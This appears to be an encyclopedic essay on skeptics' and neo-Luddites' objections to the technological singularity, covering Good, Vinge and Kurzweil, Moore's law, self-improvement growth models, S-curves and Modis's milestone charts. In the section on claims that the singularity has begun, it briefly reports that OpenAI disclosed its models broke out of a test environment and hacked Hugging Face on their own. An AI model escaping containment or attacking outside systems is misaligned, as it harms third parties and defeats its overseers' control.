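# Skeptical and Neo-Luddite Objections to the Singularity, and the Future of Moore's Law

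## The singularity, Moore's law and the two kinds of objector

The technological singularity, or "the singularity", is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence drives technological progress beyond human understanding and control. The mathematician John von Neumann discussed a similar idea in the 1950s. The British statistician I. J. Good, the American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, and the American inventor Ray Kurzweil later developed it into the forms it has today. Much of their confidence came from the growth of computing power. The best-known measure of that growth is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years at little added cost.

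Two groups object to the forecast. Skeptics say that the singularity is impossible or unlikely. Neo-Luddites, who take their name from the English machine-breakers of the 1810s, say that people should slow, refuse or dismantle powerful modern technologies. Many neo-Luddites, unlike the skeptics, find the forecast believable, which is why they fear the singularity.

### Three versions of the singularity

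Good (1966) described the mechanism behind the singularity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and each successor could do the same. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but his argument does not depend on the date.

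Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, accepted Good's runaway and argued that people can no longer foresee events once something smarter than them is driving those events. He described the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded". Vinge listed four ways to get there: an intelligent computer, a computer network that "wakes up", a very close link between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend largely on better hardware. Based mostly on the hardware trend, he wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. If it was not going to happen, he expected hardware performance to begin levelling off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware.

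In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil describes the singularity as the nearly vertical stretch of an exponential curve. Growth rates stay finite throughout, and it looks like a rupture only to people with unenhanced brains. Kurzweil expects people to keep up by merging with their machines, and he thinks it possible to say meaningful things about life afterwards. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his forecast that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with it.

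In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the research group he founded, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that these three versions support one another in their modest forms but contradict one another in their strong forms. The modest forms hold that change accelerates, that minds smarter than ours would make the future very strange, and that smarter minds could make themselves smarter still. In the strong forms, anyone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman AI to describe the year 2099 contradicts Vinge, who denies that such predictions are possible, and also Good's idea that progress speeds up sharply once machines do the research.

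One version of the singularity can therefore fail while another survives, so a skeptic has to say which one he is attacking. If chips stop improving and nothing replaces them, Kurzweil's curve breaks, but an intelligence explosion might still occur through better programs running on existing chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* calls this a "software" explosion and distinguishes it from explosions that also need better chip technology, or both better chip technology and faster chip production. If each generation of machines has more trouble designing its successor, Good's runaway might stall while computing keeps getting steadily cheaper, as Kurzweil expects. And if superhuman machines arrived but people could still forecast the future tolerably well, only Vinge's version would fail.

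### Transistors, chips and Moore's law

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch in which the voltage at one terminal controls whether current flows between two others. Computers represent information and do arithmetic by opening and closing huge numbers of these switches. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of semiconductor, nearly always silicon, on which a manufacturer forms the transistors and the wiring between them together. A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, with a name such as N2 or A14. Node names once referred to a physical dimension of the transistor, but they no longer do, so if the number in the name halves, that doesn't mean anything on the chip has shrunk by half.

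In 1965 *Electronics* magazine asked Gordon Moore, then director of research and development at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, to predict the next ten years of his industry. Moore looked at the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component. That number had been doubling every year, and he projected that it would keep doing so for at least a decade, reaching about 65,000 by 1975. Half a century later he called this "a wild extrapolation". In 1975 he revised the forecast to yearly doubling until about 1980 and doubling roughly every two years after that. People now call the second rate Moore's law. The 18-month figure often quoted instead comes from Moore's Intel colleague David House, who was predicting chip performance, not the number of transistors.

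Doubling every two years means growth of about 41% a year (the square root of two is about 1.41), or a 32-fold increase in a decade. Doubling every year, the rate before the 1975 revision, gives a 1,024-fold increase over the same period.

Nothing in physics requires either rate. Moore observed the pattern in industry data, and chipmakers then turned it into a target, using it to plan research and schedule each new generation of chips. Its long run therefore reflects both what companies were willing to pay for and what was possible with silicon. Each new generation has cost more to develop and manufacture than the last.

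### How Kurzweil gets from cheaper computing to the singularity

Kurzweil never rested his case on Moore's law alone. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, predicted that Moore's law would die "no later than the year 2019", when transistor features would be only a few atoms wide. What he tracks is price-performance, the computation per second that one dollar of hardware buys. A skeptic who shows that transistor counts have stalled has confirmed one of Kurzweil's predictions. To hurt the forecast, the skeptic must show that price-performance has stalled as well, or else break the argument somewhere further along. Taken together, the 2001 essay and the 2005 book give these premises:

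1. Feedback. Technology is an evolutionary process in which each stage supplies the tools for the next, so progress accelerates. Kurzweil has the overall rate of progress doubling every decade.
2. Succession. Any single technology follows an S-curve, fast at first and then flat, but a new technology takes over when the old one nears its limit. He plots 49 calculating machines from the twentieth century and finds five such technologies in turn: electromechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He expects three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth.
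3. Hardware. Computers will therefore match the brain's raw capacity at a low price. He multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection. The product is 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, which he expected $1,000 to buy by about 2023.
4. Software. Researchers will learn how to organise that capacity into intelligence, chiefly by scanning the brain and copying its design. The 2005 book expects effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, and machines that can pass for human in conversation by the end of the decade.
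5. Overshoot. A machine with human-level ability will pass people quickly, because it also has a computer's speed and exact memory and can copy what it has learned to other machines.
6. Self-improvement. Such machines will redesign themselves in ever shorter cycles, which lets progress continue at a pace that unaided humans could not sustain.
7. Permission. Nobody stops any of this.

Kurzweil's list of principles omits the permission premise, but the forecast depends on it. Vinge defended the premise explicitly, arguing that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a country that bans it merely guarantees that someone else will have it first.

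Kurzweil gives the feedback premise a mathematical form. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, V = aW, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to power, dW/dt = bV. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = abW, so knowledge and power both grow exponentially. He then assumes that spending on computers also grows exponentially, which makes the growth rate rise over time and produces a "double exponential". He finds this pattern in his historical data, in which price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

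The algebra is sound, but the exponential result depends on the assumption that a given amount of computation always yields the same amount of new knowledge, however much people already know. If the yield were inversely proportional to the knowledge already gained, the equation would become dW/dt = bV/W = ab, and growth would be linear instead of exponential. Kurzweil does not derive his assumption from anything deeper. Testing it requires evidence about how research productivity changes as a field matures.

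The hardware premise is stronger than it looks. Estimates of the brain's capacity vary enormously, but when price-performance doubles every year, an error by a factor of ten moves the date by only a little over three years, or nearly seven if each doubling takes two years. The step from hardware to software is weaker. Kurzweil himself calls brain-scale hardware "necessary but not sufficient", and trends in computing prices can't show when anyone will work out what to run on it.

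### Three objections

Skeptics argue that the singularity cannot or will not happen. They dispute one or more of the first six premises. Measurements of chips, prices and research output can bear directly on their objection, as can the record of AI systems. Moore was a skeptic even while the singularity's advocates were citing his law in support.

Neo-Luddites object that people should not allow the singularity to happen. This is a judgment about what is worth wanting, which measurements of transistor density cannot settle. Facts still matter, since there is little point in banning something impossible, and most people who want to stop the singularity accept a good part of the forecast. The computer scientist Bill Joy, for instance, called for "relinquishment", by which he meant that researchers should give up certain dangerous technologies. Kurzweil recalled that when the two men appeared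 together, billed as optimist and pessimist, he usually ended up defending Joy on whether the technologies were feasible, though they disagreed about what to do about them. Kurzweil also wrote a part for Ned Ludd, the Luddites' legendary leader, into a dialogue in *The Singularity Is Near*. His Ludd never doubts that machines will design their own successors, but he calls it "a precarious runaway phenomenon" and worries about ending up a pet.

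The remaining objection is a forecast that society will stop the singularity through laws, boycotts, sabotage or a general refusal to pay for it. It contradicts only the permission premise. A skeptic can predict a public revolt against AI while thinking the machines overrated, and a neo-Luddite who wants a revolt can have no hope of seeing one. Some people who make this forecast would rather the machines were built. The relevant evidence is historical and political: what happened to earlier resistance to technology, what people tell pollsters, and whether their opposition has blocked anything.

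### Claims that it has already begun

For most of the idea's history, the singularity was expected in the future, but in 2026 several heads of AI companies said it was already happening. "We're now, like, in the singularity," said Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, on a podcast released on 25 July, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, on their own. Altman sees the singularity as gradual. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* reported his view that AI has been moving along an exponential curve with no single tipping point, and noted that he had already declared humanity "past the event horizon" in a June 2025 essay.

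Elon Musk had made a similar declaration in January, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was more cautious in May, when he placed humanity in the foothills of the singularity, according to Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, CEO OpenAI*. In October, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told finance officials at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok that the year had brought convincing evidence of the singularity. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) quotes him as saying, "The singularity is here." He meant a loop in which better AI speeds up scientific discovery, which in turn makes better AI possible. He also presented a scenario, which he admitted "sounds very outlandish", in which American economic output rises from just over $30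 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030, according to Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026).

Whether these men are right depends largely on which definition of the singularity they are using. Clark can hardly have meant a completed intelligence explosion of Good's kind. In June he and Marina Favaro, of Anthropic's research arm, had published an essay on AI that builds its own successors. According to The Insider's *Компания Anthropic, создавшая Claude, призвала притормозить развитие ИИ*, Anthropic stressed at the time that this had not yet happened and was not inevitable. Around the time of the Bangkok lecture, ABC Color's *Anthropic aboga por compartir mecanismos de seguridad a falta de regulación común* (2026) listed him as one of 22 people who wrote a recent article asking governments for laws to prevent an "intelligence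 explosion", so he presumably did not think one had already taken place. Vinge's version does not fit either, because a projection of GDP four years ahead is the sort of model that his singularity would make worthless. Altman and Clark describe something closest to Kurzweil's accelerating curve, but starting almost two decades before his date of 2045.

Both men also have a financial interest in the claim. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares in November, ABC Color noted, and OpenAI was also planning a listing. That is a reason to check the claim against other evidence, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Jensen Huang also benefits from the AI boom, since his company Nvidia sells the chips that most AI runs on, but he dismissed talk of the singularity as speculation, Știrile ProTV reported.

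## Theoretical arguments that self-improvement would slow down

Good argued that machines designing better machines would lead to an intelligence explosion, but he did not show how much better each machine would be than the one that designed it, or how long it would take to build. If the gains shrink, or if each one takes longer than the last, machines could keep improving forever without an explosion. Most theoretical objections to the singularity concern the size and timing of these gains.

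An equation makes the disagreement easier to see. Let I be a machine's capability, and suppose that it improves at the rate

dI/dt = k·I^p

where k is a positive constant and the exponent p measures how strongly capability feeds back into further improvement. Dividing both sides by I gives the relative growth rate, k·I^(p−1), which is the proportional gain per year. When p is below 1, this rate falls as I rises, so growth slows in percentage terms, though it never stops. When p equals 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. When p is above 1, the rate keeps climbing and I reaches infinity on a finite date. For a machine that starts at I = 1, that date comes after 1/((p − 1)k) years.

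In the table below, k is 0.347 per year, so all three machines initially improve at a rate of one doubling every two years.

| p | Capability after t years | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + kt/2)² | about 177 years |
| 1 | e^(kt) | about 20 years |
| 2 | 1/(1 − kt) | about 2.9 years, with infinity a day later |

The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that only growth like that in the bottom row contains a singularity in the mathematical sense. Exponential growth is finite on every date, and many advocates of the singularity claim only exponential growth. However, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) finds in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that most writers on the intelligence explosion assume faster growth, usually growth that becomes infinite on a finite date. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for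 example, capability doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

The value of p is meaningless without a way to measure I. If capability grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, so switching to a logarithmic scale changes p from 1 to 0. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter gives the example of a chess program whose skill rises steadily towards perfect play, which he scores as 1. If he scores the same program as 1/(1 − I), its skill becomes infinite when it reaches perfect play, even though it makes the same moves. He finds the original scale, on which skill has a ceiling, more plausible.

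Bostrom's version splits the feedback in two by writing the rate of improvement as design effort divided by the difficulty of making further progress. If effort grows in proportion to I^a and difficulty in proportion to I^b, then the rate is proportional to I^p, where p = a − b. Skeptics argue that b is large, that a is small, or that something outside the equation slows improvement.

### Problems that get harder

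In 2011 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves used the term "complexity brake" for the rising difficulty of research. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they wrote in a passage quoted by Walsh, they need more specialised knowledge and their theories become more complicated. They expected this to slow the study of human cognition in particular, and so disputed Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out the argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that the software must come from a detailed understanding of the brain, from some way of duplicating brains, or from building an equivalent from scratch. On this argument, understanding the brain by 2045 would require a huge acceleration of science.

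The obvious reply is that people could copy the brain without understanding it. The transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argues that scanning lets people simulate systems they cannot explain. Kurzweil also relies on brain scans for much of his software. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues more carefully that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it closely, and that a close emulation would behave as intelligently as the original.

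Copying a brain avoids the complexity brake only once, however, because the emulation is about as clever as the original, and making it much cleverer requires understanding how it works. Thorstad accepts that early gains might come fast, for instance from simplifying the simulation to run more quickly. But he sees no reason to expect such gains to continue, and he notes that Bostrom concedes they might soon diminish. The complexity brake is therefore a stronger argument against an intelligence explosion than against human-level AI.

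Walsh argues for diminishing returns without reference to brains. Suppose each generation of a self-improving system gains half as much as the one before. The gains, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, add up to 1, so a system that starts at 1 never gets beyond 2, however many times it rewrites itself. This is a stricter limit than in the equation above, where capability grows without bound for any value of p as long as k stays constant.

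Roman Yampolskiy's *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) answers that shrinking gains need not have a finite total. The terms of the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, keep getting smaller, yet their sum grows without limit. This is correct, but it gives little support to the idea of an intelligence explosion because the sum grows so slowly. It takes more than 12,000 terms to pass 10 and more than 270 million to pass 20. A machine that improved on this pattern would have no upper limit, but its progress would be almost imperceptible unless each generation took drastically less time than the last.

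Yampolskiy's other, better reply is that the system's discoveries might matter more as it improves, which would offset the growing difficulty of making them. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and even a better fisherman is left with the hard ones. He supports this with figures on drug, crop and chip research. But even if every figure is right, this shows only that b is above zero. Growth slows only if a − b is below 1, so a skeptic must also say how fast design effort grows as the machines improve. Thorstad himself notes that some advocates' models already include falling research productivity.

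Theory gives little help in estimating how much more a larger machine or group could achieve. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, thought that multiplying a machine's processing capacity by n would multiply its scientific output by much more than n, because the parts of one large machine can share everything they know, while human scientists have to talk to each other (*The time scale of artificial intelligence*, 1985). Hutter writes that ant colonies seem cleverer than single ants, but he sees no clear link between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent the result is.

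### Faster thinking

The psychologist Steven Pinker objected in 2008 to the idea that computing power brings intelligence. "Sheer processing power is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems," he wrote, in a passage Walsh quotes. He added that imagining a future is not evidence that it is likely, and pointed to the domed cities and jet-pack commuting that people imagined when he was a child. Walsh, adapting an example from Vinge, argues that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess.

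Yampolskiy replies that nobody has tested whether a faster-thinking dog could learn chess. An old Intel 286 processor could not recognise live speech, but a fast enough version could, so he suggests, admittedly as a guess, that a dog with thousands of years to learn might play a decent game. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, report a stronger reply from Bostrom. He argues that a machine might think up to a million times faster than a person and so do more than a thousand years of mental work in a day. People would find it very hard to keep up with such a machine, even if it were no wiser than a good engineer.

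Pinker's objection is strongest against anyone who infers superhuman minds directly from Moore's law. Chalmers does not, because he stipulates that extra speed alone does not count as extra intelligence. He also thinks the main obstacle to AI is finding the right algorithms, so hardware trends are a poor guide to when it will arrive. Hutter also distinguishes speed from intelligence, though he notes that some algorithms make better decisions when they have more computation. Many other algorithms stop improving well short of the best answer.

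Thorstad states the objection in terms of growth rates. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 to 114 billion. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which he expects most people to find absurd. He cites a survey by the economist Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computation produced only linear gains in performance. If intelligence follows the same pattern, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow much faster than exponentially.

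Thorstad's evidence from chess ratings depends on the choice of scale. The ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying the stronger player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad invites his opponents to propose a measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially. The odds of winning at chess have, but his opponents would still have to show that those odds track the ability to design better machines.

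### The ability to design a better mind

Chalmers's argument depends on a step from machines more intelligent than any human to machines as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He supports this step with the proportionality thesis, his claim that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, a machine 10% better than its designers can build one at least 10% better again. After 73 such generations, capability has grown a thousandfold.

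The argument for an intelligence explosion depends almost entirely on gains being proportionate, meaning that the percentage improvement doesn't shrink from one generation to the next. A small shortfall, repeated often enough, would reduce the explosion to a modest improvement. If each percentage gain is nine-tenths of the one before, so that the generations improve by 10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on, the machines never get past 2.7 times their starting level.

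Walsh objects to the thesis that skill at a task is different from skill at improving oneself. A program that learned to recognise speech had learned nothing about improving its own learning algorithm, and he noted in 2016 that human researchers had made every advance in such algorithms. People likewise get better at a particular task by practising it, but find it slow and painful to learn to learn better in general.

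Yampolskiy considers this probably the strongest of Walsh's objections. He replies that a superintelligence by definition surpasses people in every field, including AI research, so it will find a way to increase intelligence if one exists. This answers the worry that a brilliant machine might be a poor AI researcher, but only by building research ability into the definition. It also leaves open whether better research would produce proportionate gains, since even a machine that outperformed every human laboratory might find each improvement harder than the last.

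To support the thesis, Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average human. In a passage Thorstad quotes, he says that a relatively small difference in design ability seems to separate inventing the computer from inventing nothing important. Thorstad objects first that Turing worked at the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so his case cannot show that large returns last through many generations. His second objection is that the example conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet they did not design computers.

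These criticisms are convincing and leave the thesis with little support, but they do not show that it is false. Thorstad's case is about the burden of proof. He grants that the singularity is physically possible but argues that a claim of sustained, accelerating growth needs far better evidence than anyone has offered. That burden is heavy for Bostrom, who expects a takeoff lasting anywhere from minutes to a few years, and lighter for Chalmers, who allows decades for each step after human-level AI and centuries for the whole process. Even the machine with p = 0.5 in the table becomes a thousand times more capable in under two centuries. Walsh predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years of 2016 and denied only that it would improve at a runaway pace.

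### Chalmers's obstacles

Chalmers also listed what might prevent an explosion, and Hutter summarises the list. It has three headings: structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles.

Some obstacles to self-improvement lie in the nature of intelligence itself, such as diminishing returns and an upper limit. Walsh notes that the laws of physics limit any computer, and that other limits might emerge from complexity, as brain size seems to limit people to between 100 and 250 stable relationships. He adds that some problems have no general method of solution, so no amount of intelligence will solve them all. Yampolskiy replies that the limits may be too far away to matter, and that a machine can be superintelligent without doing the impossible. Hutter uses a formal measure that scores an agent from zero to one by how well it achieves goals across all possible environments, so intelligence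 has an upper bound on this measure. He doubts that people are anywhere near it, though he cannot rule it out.

Human-level intelligence might also not be enough to make self-improvement take off. Walsh asks why the tipping point should be at the human level rather than anywhere else on a scale from cockroaches upwards. Yampolskiy answers that a person with unlimited pencil and paper can compute anything that any computer can, which would make human intelligence special. But an ordinary desktop computer would have the same power if it had unlimited memory, and desktop computers have never started an intelligence explosion.

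Finally, the machines might get stuck at a local maximum, a design that every small change makes worse, although a very different design would be better. Kurzweil's premise that a new technology takes over from an exhausted one amounts to a claim that engineers always find that better design. Solomonoff relied on the same premise but acknowledged how little supports it, writing of undiscovered technologies that "we only have a faith based on performance of the past."

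Correlation obstacles arise if the ability that grows is only weakly connected to the abilities people care about. A machine might become very good at designing AI systems while getting little better at curing diseases, persuading voters or running a war. Even explosive growth in its design ability would then have modest effects on the world. Thorstad makes a version of this argument when he asks why anyone should credit a machine with godlike powers merely because it scores several orders of magnitude above the average human.

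Manifestation obstacles prevent an intelligence explosion even though the capacity for one exists. Chalmers lists disasters, such as a nuclear war that sets technology back, disinclination, when people or machines could build a more intelligent successor but do not want to, and active prevention, when somebody stops them. His conclusion applies only if none of these happens, so a successful ban would not refute it. Hutter agrees with him that disinclination is the most likely of the three, though not very likely, and compares stopping AI research to the slow negotiations over climate change. Neither offers a theory of when a society refuses a technology, and recent protests and polls are better evidence on that than arguments about self-improvement.

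### Four years to infinity

One argument for a rapid singularity seems to avoid most of these difficulties because it needs faster machines but not cleverer ones. Hutter calls it the most compelling argument for a singularity and traces it to Solomonoff, though the version he quotes is Yudkowsky's. Suppose engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and programs that think as fast as the engineers take over their work. The first doubling takes two years. The programs then move to the new computers, where they do two years of thinking in one, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, and so on.

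The total time is 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... years. After n doublings, the elapsed time t is 4(1 − 1/2^n) years, and the speed S, relative to its starting value, is 2^n. As n grows, the time approaches four years and the speed approaches infinity. Eliminating n gives S = 4/(4 − t), which satisfies dS/dt = S²/4, so Solomonoff's argument is the growth model with p = 2.

Solomonoff's own calculation in 1985 was more cautious. He assumed that the cost of computing would halve every four years with a research community of constant size, that the rate of improvement would rise in proportion to the size of that community, and that artificial researchers would join it as fast as a fixed budget could pay for them. With his preferred figures, the community becomes infinite about 11 years after funding begins. He warned that such infinities usually mean the equations have broken down, and instead estimated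 a growth factor of at least 100. Slate Star Codex's *1960* recounts a famous case of such a breakdown. The physicist Heinz von Foerster found equations that matched the history of human population very closely but predicted an infinite population on 13 November 2026.

The four-year sum assumes that thinking time is the only bottleneck, but a new computer needs a factory as well as a design. Suppose that each doubling takes T years of thinking, which shrinks as the designers speed up, and F years of physical work, which does not. The doublings then take F + T years, F + T/2, F + T/4 and so on. The thinking adds up to no more than 2T, but the physical work adds F every time, so the total grows without limit. Growth settles to one doubling every F years, an ordinary exponential. Thorstad takes the general rule from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues: if nine-tenths of a process can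 go faster and one-tenth can't, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* makes the same point, also citing their work: automating most steps in research affects growth very differently from automating all of them.

For chips, F is large. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that developing a new node such as A14, building the factories and bringing them up to volume now takes five to seven years, and that "there are no shortcuts." That is longer than Solomonoff's entire infinite series would take.

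Wei's figure combines thinking and building time, so it is an upper limit on F, and AI might shorten the development stage considerably. If construction and ramp-up took three of the five years, infinitely fast designers would cut the total to three years. TSMC also works on several nodes at once, which is why it can schedule A14 for volume production in 2028 and two successors, A13 and A12, for 2029. This overlap makes chips improve more often than every five years, but the four-year sum still does not hold, because designers cannot run on chips that have not been made.

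The factory delay matters much less in a software explosion, which needs no new kind of chip. The physical part of each cycle is training and testing the next system, which takes far less time than building a chip factory. Companies can also buy more of the existing kinds of chip. Hutter thinks an intelligence explosion on fixed computing power is implausible, even with better algorithms, but he gives little argument for this.

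## Extrapolating growth curves, and how past forecasts turned out

Kurzweil's main evidence is a set of historical charts showing computing and other technologies improving exponentially for decades. The skeptics' main statistical objection is that he has mistaken the beginning of an S-curve for an exponential. The two curves look almost the same at first, so the objection is hard to prove, even though it is easy to make.

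The standard S-curve is the logistic function. A quantity N with a ceiling K grows at the relative rate r(1 − N/K), where r is the rate it would have without a ceiling. The last column of the table below gives the fraction by which a pure exponential that started level with the logistic curve exceeds it, which equals N/(K − N).

| N as a share of the ceiling | Growth rate as a share of r | Lead of the exponential |
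|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 11% |
| 13% | 87% | 15% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 900% |

Computers built in the same year often differ in price-performance by much more than 11%. If the data points scatter by a factor of two, nobody can tell the curves apart with confidence until N is around half the ceiling, when only one doubling remains. A technology that starts out doubling every two years takes 13 years to get from 1% of its ceiling to 50%. So neither enthusiasts nor skeptics can tell from a clean exponential where the ceiling is, and it could be only a decade or so away.

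In *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant, argues that every exponential in a real growth process is part of a logistic curve. He places the "knee", where growth begins to look explosive, between about 10% and 13% of the logistic curve's ceiling, because beyond that the gap between the exponential and the logistic curve would be hard to overlook. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he concludes that the growth after Kurzweil's knee will be only about ten times the growth already achieved.

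Modis is right that nothing physical grows exponentially forever, but an exponential curve has no knee, or point where growth suddenly takes off. It multiplies by the same factor every year, and where it seems to take off depends on the chart's vertical scale. The technology writer Kevin Kelly writes in his blog, The Technium, that an exponential will always seem to shoot upwards "just about now". Anyone who had applied Modis's factor of ten in 1972, when the best chips had 3,500 transistors, would have expected a ceiling near 35,000, but fifty years later the best chips had 114 billion.

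### Stacked S-curves

Kurzweil replies with his succession premise, that a new technology takes over as growth in the old one flattens. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) calls the result "a cascade of S-curves", each steeper than the last.

Whether a cascade adds up to an exponential depends on when each successor arrives and how much it raises the ceiling. If each new technology raises the ceiling a thousandfold and replaces the previous one after 20 years, the combined curve doubles every two years for as long as successors keep coming. If the multiples shrink or the intervals lengthen, the combined curve bends too and becomes one large S-curve.

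The history of computing supports Kurzweil so far. He identifies five computing technologies, with four successful handovers from one to the next. A skeptic who had worked out the limits of the vacuum tube in 1950 would have been right about those limits but wrong to expect them to stop computers from improving. But four handovers are a small sample. With no other information, Laplace's rule of succession gives a five in six chance that the next handover will succeed, and a five in eight chance that all of the next three will.

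Even that is generous, because Kurzweil studied computing after it had already become a success. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compares three ways of generating electricity. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. Nuclear electricity became two or three times more expensive, while solar modules became about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013. Solar did eventually provide a steeply improving successor to coal, but only after a century in which coal prices had shown no lasting decline.

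### The milestone chart

Kurzweil's most ambitious chart, "Countdown to Singularity", covers the history of life as well as technology. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each major event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line, with the intervals shrinking toward zero.

Critics object that Kurzweil chose the events. A deeper problem is that people remember the recent past in more detail than the distant past, which would produce the same line. Modis compiled a list of 28 milestones. He dates the Renaissance cluster 539 years before 2000 and the next cluster, the industrial revolution, 223 years before 2000. The gap of 316 years was 59% of the time then left until 2000. For all 27 intervals, from the Big Bang to the Internet, this figure is between about 35% and 90%. The list would look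 like this if history were really accelerating towards 2000, but also if its compilers had divided each period more finely the closer it was to their own. A scholar making such a list in 1500 would probably have included many events of the 1400s that nobody lists now, and his line would have pointed to 1500.

Kelly makes this objection when he says that any log-log graph will show a singularity at time zero, the present. This is true of Kurzweil's chart but not of every such graph, since events that came regularly once a century would give a flat line. Kelly also notes that the chart stops some 30 years before the present. If each wait is about half the time remaining until the present, an event one year ago should have been followed by an equally important one within six months, and another three months after that.

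Kurzweil answered the charge of hand-picking milestones by plotting 15 lists by different compilers, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The lists show the same acceleration. This addresses his own bias but not any bias the compilers share, and they were all looking back from roughly the same date. The skeptic Modis reached the opposite conclusion from largely the same lists, so his data are no more independent. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), he says he distilled his 28 milestones from 13 sources, and that Kurzweil's book charts the data behind them.

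### Modis's missing milestones

Modis uses the list to make a forecast. He assumes that all 28 milestones are equally important, and defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The complexity added is therefore inversely proportional to that time. He fits two curves to these values, one exponential and one with the bell shape of a logistic curve's growth rate, and extends them to predict the dates of future milestones.

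| Milestone | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

While preparing a lecture for September 2021, Modis found that none of the five exponential milestones had appeared, which he took as evidence against the singularity.

It is evidence against that particular exponential. But if the series in Modis's table is continued, the waits get so short that infinitely many milestones arrive by about 2022, more than two decades before Kurzweil's date for the singularity. The choice between the curves also depends on very little data, since Modis says they fit the past about equally well except at the last point. That point is the 45 years between the cluster around 1950 (the transistor, DNA and nuclear energy) and the Internet in 1995. Extending the exponential in his table backwards gives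 a wait of about 29 years. If his sources had ranked the personal computer with the Internet, most of that discrepancy would have disappeared.

Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a new milestone, comparable to the Internet or the printing press. It came 28 years after milestone 28. The exponential fit had given 14 years and the logistic fit 38, so the exponential was off by 14 years and the logistic by 10. Modis still concludes that complexity is at its peak, and now expects the next milestone around 2050 to 2052.

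The new study starts with the domestication of fire and reports an almost perfect fit, but Modis acknowledges that everything before the Renaissance follows a pure exponential and barely affects the position of the peak. The evidence for a downturn therefore comes from the few milestones since then. Modis and a colleague wrote one of the four main lists of milestones, and ChatGPT supplied another, which Modis checked and edited.

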